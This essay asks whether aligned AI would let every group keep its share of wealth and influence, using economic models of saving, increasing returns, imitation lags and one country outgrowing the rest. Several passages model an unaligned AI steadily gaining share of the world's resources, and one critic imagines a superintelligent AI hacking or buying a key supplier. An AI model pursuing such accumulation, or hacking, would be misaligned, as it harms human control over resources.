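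Zhu and colleagues simulated both sides, so no human user could notice a bad deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and their belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods based on one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

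In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The mean price was about $20, so buyers and sellers each gained roughly an eighth of the price by having Opus. In the most striking case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

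The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Users also could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard, because such instructions made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic had allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

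This was a low-stakes pilot study among volunteers at the company that makes both models. Still, it tests something close to the claim that aligned AI would let every group keep its share of influence. Everyone had the same budget and an agent that was trying to help them, and those with the weaker agent did worse. They could catch up by switching to the better model if they could afford it and get it in time. But people who don't know they are losing have little reason to switch. The price gap is a loss on each trade, so its effect on someone's share of wealth depends on how much they trade and whether the gap persists.

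Other evidence suggests that a stronger model won't always win more for its user. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining between buyers and suppliers using OpenAI models, with 240 runs for each model at each retail price. Giving the buyer a more capable model did not necessarily increase the buyer's share of the gains, because more capable models tended towards balanced outcomes. This would help the side with the weaker agent only as long as the stronger side accepted it, and a company that wants the best possible price has good reason to look for a model that bargains harder.

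Equally capable AI might not be enough to protect individuals either. The essay on AI representatives argues that a corporation could have many AI agents that share information and work towards one aim, while the agents of separate individuals would have different aims and find it harder to act together. One reader objected that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. Another thought that in an open contest the rich would buy more agents, and smarter and faster ones, while the reckless would gain by supervising theirs less. This reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that these representatives debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. The essay concludes that people would need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, and that personal AI would help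 only a little.

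## When do shares stay constant as wealth grows?

Even if every group has equally good AI and can earn the same return on what it owns, their shares of wealth can change, because a group's wealth grows more slowly if it spends its profits than if it reinvests them.

### The share equation

Let sᵢ be group i's share of all wealth, and gᵢ the rate at which its wealth grows. Its share then changes at the rate

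dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where ḡ = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here ḡ is the growth rate of total wealth, which equals the average of the groups' growth rates weighted by their shares. If a group holds 20 per cent of wealth and its wealth grows at 7 per cent a year while the total grows at 5 per cent, its share rises by about 0.4 percentage points in a year. All shares stay constant only if every group's wealth grows at the same rate.

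With two groups, the ratio of their wealth is easier to follow, because it grows at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two investment funds, one of which triples its money every year while the other doubles it. If they start equal, the faster fund holds 60 per cent of the total after one year, 88 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten, even though the slower fund has by then grown to 1,024 times its original size.

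Smaller differences in growth rates take longer to change shares of wealth. With continuous compounding, a group that starts with 1 per cent of wealth and grows at 6 per cent a year, while everyone else grows at 5, needs about 460 years to reach half. If the rates are 60 and 50 per cent, it needs only about 46. The group grows 1.2 times as fast in both cases, but the time depends on the gap in percentage points, which is ten times as wide in the second. So if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, differences in saving that would have taken centuries to change shares substantially could do so within a lifetime.

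### Is the loss from saving less a one-time loss?

The eleventh way Christiano says the assumption could fail is that people want things besides influence over the long-run future. Suppose an AI with 1 per cent of all resources invests everything, while humans invest a tenth of their 99 per cent and spend the rest on themselves. Total investment is then 10.9 per cent of all resources, and the AI's 1 per cent gives it about 9 per cent of long-run influence. Christiano judged that the AI would gain such an advantage only once.

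Wei Dai called this "too glib". He wasn't sure it was true, and he thought that even if it was, the advantage could make humanity lose much of the future's potential value, especially if people would on reflection have wanted to give the long term more weight.

Whether the loss happens only once depends on how people's spending changes as they get richer. In each row of this table, the AI starts with 1 per cent of wealth and reinvests everything, and all investments return 5 per cent a year.

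| What humans spend | What happens to the AI's share |
|---|---|
| Nine tenths of their wealth, once | Rises to 9% and stays there |
| A fixed sum every year, equal to 2% of their original wealth | Rises towards 1.7% |
| A tenth of their returns every year | Reaches half after about 920 years and approaches 100% |
| Nine tenths of their returns every year | Reaches half after about 100 years and approaches 100% |

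The fixed sum does little damage because humans could pay it forever from a fund containing 40 per cent of their original wealth, while the other 60 per cent grew as fast as the AI's wealth. At a return of 50 per cent a year, the fund would need only 4 per cent of their wealth. But if spending rises in proportion to wealth, human wealth permanently grows more slowly than the AI's, and the AI's share keeps rising.

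So Christiano's claim holds if people's spending eventually levels off, or at least falls far enough behind their wealth. History gives some reason to doubt that it will. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting what people would buy once machines made everything plentiful. The Mongolian might have expected people to get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy. Trammell was discussing whether human services will keep their place in the economy, but his example also suggests that people's wants can grow with their wealth.

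The first row of the table also assumes that later generations spend none of the invested tenth. If each generation spends nine tenths of what it inherits and invests the rest, the AI holds 9 per cent after the first generation, 50 per cent after the second and 91 per cent after the third.

Humans could reinvest everything too, so they literally have a strategy as good as the AI's, but they may not want to live that way. Christiano's argument that humans keep 99 per cent of the future holds only if they use that strategy.

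Some people may be willing to reinvest everything they earn. Suppose the owners of a tenth of human wealth do so, while all other humans spend their entire returns. The AI again approaches 9 per cent of all wealth, and the frugal humans approach 91 per cent. Humans as a whole have lost little, but the people who owned nine tenths of human wealth now have almost none of the total. Christiano made a related argument in 2013, that those who care most about the future will have a disproportionate effect on the next generation. *Should we expect the future to be good* treats this as the first premise of Christiano's case for optimism, and criticises that case. The premise supports optimism only if the people who care most about the future want good things for everyone else.

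### Why the most patient owner can end up with everything

In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differed in patience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy that has stopped changing and in which households can't borrow. In such an economy, the most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages.

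Suppose one household will put off spending only if it earns at least 3 per cent a year, and all the others need 4 per cent. As households accumulate capital, each extra machine adds less to output, so the return falls. When it drops below 4 per cent, the less patient households start to spend their capital, while the patient one goes on saving. The return stops falling at 3 per cent, and by then only the patient household has any capital left, no matter who was rich at the start.

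Becker's proof doesn't show that an economy would ever reach this state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove that it would if time runs continuously, with the most patient household owning everything from some finite time onward. If households instead make decisions at intervals, such as once a year, the economy may never reach that state. Economists have constructed examples in which wealth moves in endless cycles, and one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

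Mitra and Sorger assume that households live forever, foresee all future prices and never become more or less patient. Real families don't fit this well, since a careful saver may have extravagant children. An AI system with a fixed goal might fit it better. The number of households also has to stay fixed. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy where new people keep arriving without any wealth. They find that less patient people may then hold capital in the long run too.

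In Ramsey's economy, the falling return eventually stops the patient household from accumulating more. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that full automation would remove this limit. Machines lose value today when there aren't enough workers to use them, but robots that need no workers could stay useful however many there were. High savers' wealth could then keep growing faster than everyone else's indefinitely, and other people would lose share even if they never drew down their savings.

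Trammell and Patel give four conditions under which inequality would stop rising after full automation. Everyone would have to face the same tax rate, avoid sudden gains or losses of wealth, save at the same rate and earn the same return. Growth rates in the share equation would differ mainly if one of these conditions failed. Even if all four held, they suggest, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

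Trammell and Patel doubt that the last two conditions would hold. The rich have tended to save more than the poor and can often earn higher returns. The argument about saving holds as long as some people persistently save more than others, for any reason. In the past, wars and spendthrift heirs broke up large fortunes. Trammell and Patel think AI might prevent this by making the world more stable, giving people more control over what their descendants do with an inheritance, or letting owners live forever.

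### Patience and accurate beliefs

Equally patient investors can still see their wealth grow at different rates if some of them predict the future better. According to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions* (2000), investors who predict accurately become the most prosperous among those with the same discount factor, the weight a person gives to the next period relative to this one. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich* (2006) extends this to people with different discount factors. It shows that in economies where nobody can gain without someone else losing, only discount factors and beliefs determine whose consumption shrinks towards zero in the long run.

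Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two in a single number for each investor i, called the survival index:

index of i = log βᵢ − Σ p log(p/qᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the investor's discount factor, p is the true probability of each event, and qᵢ is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum runs over all possible events and is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct. If an investor's index is lower than another's, their share of wealth shrinks toward zero over time.

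Suppose two investors bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Ann knows that it is fair, and Bob thinks it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If they are equally patient, Bob's error makes Ann's wealth grow about 2 per cent faster than his per toss on average. If they also start with the same amount, she will typically hold almost nine tenths of their combined wealth after 100 tosses. But if Bob's discount factor is 0.98 and Ann's is 0.95, his greater patience adds about 3 per cent per toss to his growth relative to hers. This outweighs the effect of his error, so he eventually holds nearly all the wealth.

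In this model, good AI could only partly help Ann and Bob. An aligned AI can correct its user's beliefs, which removes one advantage a rival might have. But a user's patience is part of what the user wants, so an AI that saved more than its user wished would no longer be serving that user, even if it preserved more of the user's influence.

The survival results also depend on how the economy works. Blume and Easley assume that total resources stay below some fixed limit, and warn in *The Market Organism* that their conclusions may fail if the total grows too quickly. This is a serious restriction for a world in which AI speeds up growth. If people expect to be much richer later, the speed at which they tire of extra consumption also affects how much they save. A standard rule in growth theory says that a person's spending grows at the rate

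(r − ρ)/γ

where r is the return on savings, ρ measures impatience, and γ is the percentage by which the value of an extra purchase falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If r is 10 per cent and ρ is 2 per cent, someone with a γ of 1 increases their spending by 8 per cent a year, and someone with a γ of 2 by only 4. The second person is just as patient, but spends more early on and steadily loses share. An AI that wants as much of something as possible, and values the billionth unit as much as the first, has a γ of zero. It would invest everything for as long as r exceeded ρ. So humans could lose share to an AI that is no more patient than they are.

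People also need to be able to insure against or bet on every possible event. Without such markets, accurate beliefs may even be a disadvantage. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which some investors are too optimistic about an asset and drive up its price. Investors with correct beliefs see that saving now earns a poor return, so they spend more. The optimists keep saving, and over time the investors with correct beliefs lose all their wealth.

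### Can a majority tax the savers?

If humans hold most resources and control the government, they could respond to a high-saving AI by taxing it. Trammell and Patel think a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became unusually generous.

Such a tax lowers the savers' growth rate in the share equation. Suppose the AI reinvests all its returns, humans reinvest only a tenth of theirs, and both earn the same return. A tax that took 90 per cent of the AI's returns would make their wealth grow at the same rate. If humans reinvested nine tenths, a tax of 10 per cent would be enough. The government could set the tax somewhat lower if it invested the revenue for its citizens instead of spending it.

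A tax at the same rate on everyone's returns would narrow the gap in growth rates, but the AI's wealth would still grow faster. Taxing large fortunes more heavily would come closer to equalising growth, but an AI might divide its wealth among many companies to avoid the higher rates. The tax would also fall on humans who save for the long term. If the AI could avoid it and they couldn't, the tax would make humanity's position worse.

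Governments would also have to agree with one another. If one country refused to tax capital, wealth held there would grow faster than wealth elsewhere and would eventually make up most of the total. Trammell and Patel's tax would therefore have to be global, and each country would have a reason to stay out of it to attract investors. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right* (Economic Forces, 2026), a reply to their essay, lists international coordination and who actually pays such taxes among the issues that are easy to confuse in this debate. In today's economy, workers may pay part of a tax on capital, because if investors respond by building fewer machines, workers become less productive and their wages fall. If production were fully automated, there would be few wages to reduce, so more of the tax would fall on the owners of capital.

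Timing could be the hardest part of taxing savers. While an AI holds 1 per cent of wealth, the majority can easily tax it but may see little need to. By the time it holds half, it may have enough political influence to block the tax. The tax also requires an agreement, unlike the copying in Christiano's argument, and people would have to keep enforcing it for as long as they wanted to spend a larger share of their returns than the AI does.

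## Do larger groups grow faster than smaller ones?

A tax on savers can hold shares steady if every group earns the same return per dollar invested, but large groups often earn more. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million developing the same medicine. One sells it to ten million patients and the other to one million, so the research costs the first company $10 a patient and the second $100. The smaller company has copied its rival's strategy exactly, but at the same price it earns less per sale. Economists call this increasing returns, which means that doubling a group's holdings more than doubles its gains.

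Christiano's definition allows larger groups to grow faster, because it compares an unaligned AI only with human groups of about the same size. But the claim that every group would keep its share of influence requires a small country to grow as fast as a large one. If there are increasing returns, the small country will grow more slowly, however good its AI is.

### Why size can pay

The most familiar reason larger groups might grow faster is that unit costs fall with scale. A factory needs a building and managers whether it makes a hundred cars or a hundred thousand, so each car costs less as output rises. The saving runs out when the factory is full and the company has to build another. A company can spread research costs much further, because it pays for a discovery once and can then use it any number of times. Training an AI model is similar, although the company also needs computing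 power for every answer the model gives.

Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Path dependence* explains that a railway benefits from using the same track gauge as many connecting railways. A small railway that adopts the common gauge gets this benefit too, so network effects favour popular standards but not necessarily large users.

Products can also improve with use. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once designers had experience of them in flight. An AI company with many users can learn from more of its model's mistakes. If it keeps those lessons private, its smaller rivals don't benefit.

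Size can also be a disadvantage. Arthur notes that hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. Large organisations also spend a lot on coordinating people. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that these costs rise faster than the number of people involved, which is why companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could remove most of this limit. If copies of one AGI, all aligned with the chief executive, did all the work, nobody would need to monitor staff or settle disputes between departments.

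Dai thinks some countries might therefore put their whole economy under a single AGI and outcompete those that refused. Any country with a good enough AGI could do this, so we can't tell from this argument which would win. But coordination costs now protect small organisations from large ones, and AGI would mostly remove that protection.

### Luck and the Pólya urn

Shares can drift apart even without increasing returns. The Pólya urn model starts with an urn containing, say, 1 red ball and 9 blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the balls are units of wealth and the colours are groups, each new unit goes to a group with probability equal to its current share.

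After one draw, red holds 2 balls out of 11 with probability 1/10, and 1 out of 11 with probability 9/10. Its expected share is

(1/10)(2/11) + (9/10)(1/11) = 1/10

which is what it started with. The same is true of every later draw, so red's expected share stays at 10 per cent forever. Its actual share settles down at a level that depends on luck, mostly in the early draws. The probability that this level is below z is 1 − (1 − z)⁹. Red therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of ending below 1 per cent, and a 13 per cent chance of ending above 20. If the urn starts with 10 red balls and 90 blue ones, each draw matters less, and the chance that red ends below 1 per cent is under one in a million.

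Christiano argues that each group would get its share "on average", and this holds for the urn even when red ends up with almost nothing. Groups that care about more than the average could agree in advance to share their gains and losses.

Now suppose a group's chance of getting the next unit is proportional to the square of what it holds. Red's chance on the first draw falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 82, and each unit blue wins lowers it further. Red has an 89 per cent chance of never winning another unit, whereas in the original urn it is certain to win again eventually. Under the squared rule, one group sooner or later starts winning every new unit, and its share approaches 100 per cent. This is usually the group that started ahead, but a few lucky early draws can put the other group in that position.

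In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) found a similar pattern in how people choose technologies. In his model, half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, each buys once, and every purchase makes the chosen technology better for later buyers.

Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer values their favourite 9 points more than the other, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first everyone buys their favourite, so each purchase raises or lowers A's lead by 1, like a coin toss. Once A is 10 purchases ahead, even people who naturally prefer B choose A, and nobody buys B again. On average, it takes 100 purchases for one technology to get 10 ahead. If A is already 5 ahead, it has a 75 per cent chance of winning. *Arthur's model of competing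 technologies with increasing returns* points out that the calculation is the same as for a gambler who keeps betting until either he or his opponent is broke. If each purchase instead made a technology worse for later buyers, a large lead would drive buyers to the other one, and the two would end up sharing the market.

Arthur concluded that the winning technology need not be the better one, that nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand alone, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. His 1983 paper gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers can use either side of the road. Once one side is clearly ahead, everyone joins it, and a small payment for switching sides would not change that.

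In these examples, though, the winner is a technology or convention, not a group of people. Every driver on the island can use the winning side. Arthur assumed that both technologies were open to everyone and explicitly excluded patents and trade secrets. A winning technology or convention gives a group influence over other people only if the group owns it and can charge for it or refuse to share it.

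### When growth speeds up with size

Equal growth rates keep shares constant, but suppose a group's percentage growth rate is itself proportional to its size x. In suitable units, this gives

dx/dt = x², so x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t)

where x₀ is the group's starting size. The formula reaches infinity at time 1/x₀, which comes sooner for a larger group. Here is what happens to two groups that start at 60 and 40:

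| Larger group | Smaller group | Larger group's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| Growing without limit | Approaching 120 | Approaching 100% |

The smaller group gets richer the whole time. It has tripled in size by the time its share vanishes.

Squaring is a strong assumption, but any growth rate that rises as a fixed positive power of size eventually gives the same result. If the growth rate is proportional to the square root of size, the smaller group reaches about 1,190 by the time the larger group's size goes to infinity.

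AI could make economies grow faster as they get larger. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews arguments that AI could make economies grow ten times as fast as today's richest ones do. One argument relies on increasing returns from technological progress. An economy can't currently use its extra output to buy more workers, but it could if AI replaced human labour. The additional AI workers would produce more goods and inventions, which would pay for still more AI workers. The paper also considers reasons growth might stay slower, including tasks that remain hard to automate, regulation, and people's preference for things made by humans.

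No real group can grow forever. Suppose both groups stop growing when they reach 1,000. When the larger group gets there, the smaller is at 107, and the larger holds about 90 per cent of the total. The smaller group takes about 50 per cent longer than the larger one to reach 1,000. Each then holds half, so the group that started with 40 per cent has gained share. But if both draw on the same limited stock of land, metals or energy, the larger group can take most of it while it is ahead, and there may be too little left for the smaller one to catch up.

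The majority claim depends on how humans are divided. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1 unit and humans have 99, split among 990 groups with 0.1 each. If every group follows the squared growth rule separately, the AI's size becomes infinite when the human groups' total has grown only from 99 to 110. Christiano avoided this problem by dividing humans into 99 groups as large as the AI. Even then, a little luck would put one of the hundred competitors ahead, and it could take almost everything. By symmetry, the winner would be human 99 times out of 100, so humans could expect 99 per cent of the future on average, as Christiano said, but with a 1 per cent chance of getting almost nothing.

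### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson applied this kind of growth to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. He first considers countries that follow the same accelerating growth path and don't trade or copy each other's technology.

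In his example, one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's, a ratio of 60 to 40. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, that is a lead of 14 years. The lead stays at 14 years as both countries grow faster, but each year of it becomes a larger gap in output. When output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the other and makes up more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

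Countries that trade with each other can grow as one group. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, tried to grow on its own, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it as a bloc with three quarters of world output. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks leadership in AI might bring a country to that point, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share of one quarter can't rise eightfold, so he multiplies American output relative to everyone else's by eight. The ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States about 72 per cent. The same calculation takes China from a fifth to two thirds. The analogy is loose, since Britain must have started with no more than an eighth of world output. The United States and its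 allies together already produce more than half.

Such a country would still depend on others for essential goods, especially computer chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share, and if its economy soon doubled every year or faster, it would quickly make up the loss. It could also reduce its dependence gradually.

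Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. To stop them, the leader's government would have to guard its secrets and block many of its own companies' profitable sales abroad. Those companies would want to sell because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and workers, most of which are in other countries. Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He suggests that such an effort might be made by a small group after a coup, or by the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries.

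A bloc that won this way might not stay together. If 100 people hold equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson thinks people might foresee this and refuse to start, but a shared ideology or a government able to prevent breakaways could overcome their fear. Even if the process stopped after the first round, the example would be worrying for the claim that every group could keep its share, because nearly half of the people would already have lost theirs.

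Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and buildings, and has nine months before its rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion by the end of the nine months. Davidson first estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and thought the company was unlikely to succeed. He later decided success was more plausible, because AI might already have improved far beyond AGI when the nine months began.

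In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on an online forum, one critic thought a small lead in AI would be enough for a country to do so, because others couldn't copy its products in time. If the leader's AI made progress a hundred times as fast as people do, human engineers elsewhere would still take months to understand each new product, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson had assumed that other countries would have powerful AI of their own and could use it to copy. He accepted that a six-month lead during very rapid AI progress might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But if AI progress then slowed while factories were still growing, he thought the others might have years to catch up.

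Davidson also argued that existing companies could demand much of the profit in return for their cooperation. ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, could refuse a bad offer from the leader and deal with its rival six months later. Governments could tax whatever the leader produced in their territory. The critic replied that a superintelligent AI could probably get round ASML by buying it, hacking it or hiring its staff. The critic also argued that money would be of little use to other countries if the leader kept its best technology for itself.

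Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace questioned how much power economic dominance would bring. He pointed out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that an economic lead this large would probably bring technology that could eventually disable those weapons.

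### What the AI industry shows

AI companies have large fixed costs and learn from use, so the industry might be expected to concentrate, and parts of it have. Davidson describes ASML as a strong monopoly, and thinks many other steps in chip production are about as dominated as the one led by TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. He expected a leading AI company to take many months to replace ASML, even with ASML's suppliers working for it, because ASML built up its factories over many years.

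Leads in AI models have been much less secure. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, reasons at length before it answers. Forethought notes that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing o1 with a graph showing that performance improved with more computing power per answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by using and improving on American training methods. A company that sells access to its model also lets rivals train their own models on its output. In the 2025 discussion, Davidson put the leading company's recent advantage at about three months.

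Increasing returns have thus given more lasting power to the companies that make the equipment than to the developers who use it. A rival can learn a training method from a graph or a paper, but it needs machines, suppliers and experienced staff to match ASML. If AI systems took over research, model developers might become harder to copy, because their methods would no longer depend on people who publish, change jobs and talk to colleagues.

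### How a small group can keep up

A group that can't grow fast alone may be able to join others. Suppose three groups hold 40, 35 and 25 units and follow the squared growth rule. If they grow separately, the group with 40 outgrows the other two. If those two pool their resources, they hold 60 units and outgrow it, like the larger group in the table above. If all three pool, they grow as one, and a contract can keep their shares at 40, 35 and 25 per cent forever. Davidson describes a natural deal of this kind, where countries divide the gains from trade so that their shares of world output stay constant.

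Pooling works if the partners can combine what makes size valuable, such as their research or customers, and if none can later expel the others. Small groups are in a stronger position when the largest bloc needs them to reach a majority. A group with 5 per cent can demand a lot from a bloc with 48 per cent, but not from one with 80. The small group also has to join before the largest bloc has grown far ahead.

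A smaller group could also buy part of the leading company. Even if production has increasing returns, owning shares doesn't, because someone with $1,000 of a company's shares earns the same percentage return as someone with $1 billion. The owners of the smaller medicine company in the opening example could sell it and buy shares in the larger one. From then on, their wealth would grow as fast as that of the larger company's other owners, although richer households may have access to better investments.

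The leader has to be willing to sell shares, though. Once investors recognise a likely winner, they bid up its shares, and most of the gain goes to those who already own them. Shareholders also need courts that can make the company pay them, and courts might be unable to do this if an unaligned AI ran the company or a foreign government seized the shares. Even shareholders who are paid may have little say in what the company does, so buying shares protects their wealth better than their political influence.

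Small groups can also keep their share if they can use what larger ones discover. In the squared rule, each group's growth rate depends on its own size. If it depended instead on the combined size of all groups, because every invention was available to everyone, all groups would grow at the same accelerating rate, and shares of 60 and 40 per cent would never change. Partial sharing also helps a great deal. If nine tenths of the growth rate depends on the combined size and one tenth on the group's own, the larger group's share rises from 60 to about 64 per cent while the total grows a thousandfold, compared with 99.9 per cent if nothing is shared.

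Learning from the leader works only for groups that have the machines, energy and skilled labour or AI to use the knowledge, and that get it before it is out of date. It also gives the leader a reason to keep secrets. When many companies compete, each gains from selling its products even if the buyers learn from them, so knowledge tends to leak out. A single company or government that wanted a larger share of the world, even if that made it poorer for a while, would have much more reason to keep its knowledge secret.

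## What does it cost to copy late?

Even when every group eventually learns what the leader has discovered, most learn it late, and the leader grows in the meantime. Economists call a lasting gain from being early a first-mover advantage. Its size depends on how fast a new strategy makes its users grow and on the imitation lag, the time between one group first using the strategy and another group copying it.

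### The lag formula

Suppose two groups are equally rich and neither is growing. One of them finds a strategy that makes its wealth grow at a steady rate g, and the other starts using the same strategy L years later. From then on, the follower is always as rich as the leader was L years earlier, so

follower's wealth ÷ leader's wealth = exp(−gL)

Here g is the continuously compounded rate. It is about 0.03 for growth of 3 per cent a year, and about 2.1 if wealth doubles every four months. The ratio stays the same for as long as both groups keep growing at that rate. This table gives the follower's share of their combined wealth, which was 50 per cent at the start:

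| Growth of wealth | Follower four months late | Follower one year late |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| 30% a year | 47.8% | 43.5% |
| Doubling every year | 44.2% | 33.3% |
| Doubling every four months | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Doubling every month | 5.9% | 0.02% |

If both groups were already growing before the discovery, the follower's loss depends only on the extra growth it misses. A follower that moves from 3 per cent growth to 10 per cent a year late ends up with a 48.4 per cent share. If it is also a year late in moving from 10 per cent to 30, its share falls to 44.2 per cent, the same as if it had moved straight from 3 to 30 a year late. So a group can be late to every new strategy without losing more share each time, provided that the new strategies only maintain the old growth rate.

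If growth accelerates, the follower falls further and further behind. Suppose the leader's wealth doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. A follower one year behind has half as much as the leader after the first year, a quarter after the second, a sixteenth after the third and 1/256 after the fourth, even though its own growth is also accelerating. Davidson's country with a 14-year lead pulled away from its rival in the same way.

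The majority claim can hold despite some delay. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1 per cent of all wealth finds the strategy first, and 99 human groups of the same size all copy it a year later. If the strategy doubles wealth every four months, the AI's share rises to about 7 per cent. A two-year lag would give it 39 per cent. If wealth doubles every month, a one-year lag is enough to give it 98 per cent. Aligned AI that works out such strategies for itself should shorten the lag, but some lag remains if it finds them later than its rival does.

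### Can the follower catch up?

A late follower can catch up, just as a small group can, if growth levels off while there are still enough resources left for it to use. It then reaches the leader's final size L years after the leader does.

If the leader and the follower draw on the same limited resource, though, the loss can be permanent. Suppose their holdings double every four months and the follower is a year behind. When the resource runs out, the leader holds about 89 per cent of it and the follower is left with 11 per cent. A leader can also make its advantage permanent by getting everyone to adopt a standard it owns, by signing exclusive contracts with the best suppliers, or by persuading a government to license only existing firms. If its lead includes weapons, it could also use force.

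Copying late has some advantages, because followers can skip experiments that failed for the leader. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, so a company that copies can avoid a large expense. If it invests what it saves, it may grow faster than the leader and narrow the gap.

Christiano's point that settling space some decades later makes little difference is about how much there will be to divide, not who gets it. If whoever reaches a star first owns it, and everyone's ships travel at the same speed, a group with a ten-year head start gets every star it heads for, even if the journey takes a million years.

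The follower could send faster ships. Over 10,000 light years, a ship travelling at 99.1 per cent of the speed of light makes up a ten-year delay on one travelling at 99 per cent. But the leader can speed up too. Some think this race would force the competitors to burn most of the matter near them as fuel. Others think that, so close to the speed of light, extra fuel soon adds too little speed to be worthwhile. An agreement to divide space before anyone sets out would avoid the race, but the groups would have to make it while the followers still had enough power to bargain.

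### How far behind are the followers in AI?

Researchers have measured the lag between AI developers in several ways. Many measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. This standard was fairly generous, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test results. If Epoch had required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would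 have been six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months under the generous standard.

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model that few people have tested.

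*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only skill at hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in which a model has to break into a simulated company network step by step. On one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

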